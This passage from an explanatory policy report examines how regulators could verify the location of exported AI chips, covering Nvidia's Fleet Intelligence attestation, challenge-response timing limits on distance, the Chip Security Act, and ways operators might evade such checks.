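Every intermediary adds another connection to secure. In the Danish example, the routing platform receives the contract summaries, then opens its own connection to a host. The platform could accept a report from the Frankfurt host, but the Danish company would still have to trust that the platform sent the request there.

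### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already attests some chips on a large scale through Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data centers. The operator installs a small program on each server that sends readings such as temperature, power and utilization to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program can also collect signed measurements from each GPU, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's verification service returns a pass or fail.

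The fleet check covers Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, it works only on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. An operator that turns on that mode to let customers tie their jobs to a chip therefore loses the fleet check and would have to arrange a separate one.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. The software is supposed to help them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia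 tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

It is also unclear how the software will verify location. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes no such test. It tells operators to assign machines to "compute zones", which can be data centers, states or countries. In Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the program, the zone is an optional label that the operator types in, so an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor".

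Nvidia collects the network address of each GPU that uses its verification service, but a virtual private network can disguise the address. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said which method it will use in audits or when the requirement will start.

### How response time limits distance

A timing test is harder to fool than a label because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. The signature matters because without it a nearby computer could answer in the chip's place. If the whole exchange takes t milliseconds and the chip needs at least s milliseconds to sign, the maximum distance is:

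distance ≤ (t − s) ÷ 2 × signal speed

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 1. That leaves at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away along a fiber route. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and get a limit of 600 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

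A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away, but can't remove the travel time to make it look closer. The verifier should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest answer.

Variable signing time can make a location test too imprecise to be useful. If signing takes between 50 and 70 milliseconds, the verifier can safely subtract only 50 from the response time, and the remaining 20 milliseconds can add 2,000 kilometers to the maximum distance. A location test therefore needs a quick answer with predictable timing, which a full attestation report may not provide.

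El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, describes a version that uses several reference servers around the world. Each server places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. This can rule out China without identifying the country the chip is in. For example, a 200-kilometer circle around Singapore also includes southern Malaysia and several Indonesian islands. Near a border, the server has to be very close to the chip. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds, not counting signing time, to rule out China, even assuming the signal travels no faster than it does in fiber.

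INF Tech's cluster would also have passed the test, because the chips were in Jakarta, where Indosat said they were. To apply the November 2026 rule, BIS would still have to know who was using them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to allow reliable checks on whether they have gone to a prohibited destination. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

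The mechanism doesn't have to involve attestation. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce could therefore choose signed timing tests or send people to count the machines. CSET concluded in September 2026 that timing tests were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

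Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 3, 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but the Act is likely to become law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies and could give BIS firmer legal ground for its November rule.

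Under the committee's text, Commerce would have up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. The text covers chip exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The requirement probably wouldn't apply to chips already installed abroad unless they moved or changed use.

### Objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying that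 his bill would work, but Nvidia announced in 2025 that it had built location software, which supports his account.

Nvidia has also objected to hidden trackers, but a timing test doesn't need a secret device. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." In December 2025, Nvidia said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, and presented its fleet software as optional. It has published the software's code, so customers can examine what it sends, and says the software can't change the GPU's settings.

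China's more serious worry is that the United States could use such a feature to interfere with the chips. Its cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about possible backdoors. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify location without weakening the chips' security. This is a good reply for the Act, since answering a challenge doesn't give anyone control of the chip. It would be less convincing for the bill Foster plans to introduce next year. Infobae reports that under this bill, an advanced chip would have to verify a license before connecting, and a government that could refuse the license might be able to stop the chip from working.

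Finally, Nvidia doubts that the problem is large enough to need a remedy. In October 2026, it called the known diversion "insignificant" and very small compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's estimate of about two million disguised imports suggests a much larger problem, although smuggling is hard to measure.

### When the operator is the one being checked

Security researchers have found that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation. This may be a small risk for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company and worries about a dishonest employee, because the cloud company guards the building. But an export regulator's suspect is the cloud company itself, which has the machines for years and may have a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars to protect. A valid report is still good evidence that the operator hasn't made a mistake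 or told a simple lie, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as conclusive when the operator has a strong motive to cheat.

An operator can also stop answering, which is easier. Nvidia's manual gives the commands for stopping the fleet program and removing a server from the service, and operators have legitimate reasons to use them, such as repairs. In a cluster of 36,000 B200s with 1% out of service, 360 chips would not respond on any given day, more than the 334 needed to exceed the November 2026 threshold. An inspector would have to look for chips that don't respond for weeks, and BIS could treat an unexplained failure to respond as it treats a data center's refusal to answer its supplier's questions.

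An inspector then has to visit the site. The inspector could send new challenges from inside the building and compare the keys that sign the responses with the serial numbers on the machines, including some machines that passed the remote check. The visit would have to be unannounced, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, makes this point about the periodic audits in the Chip Security Act.
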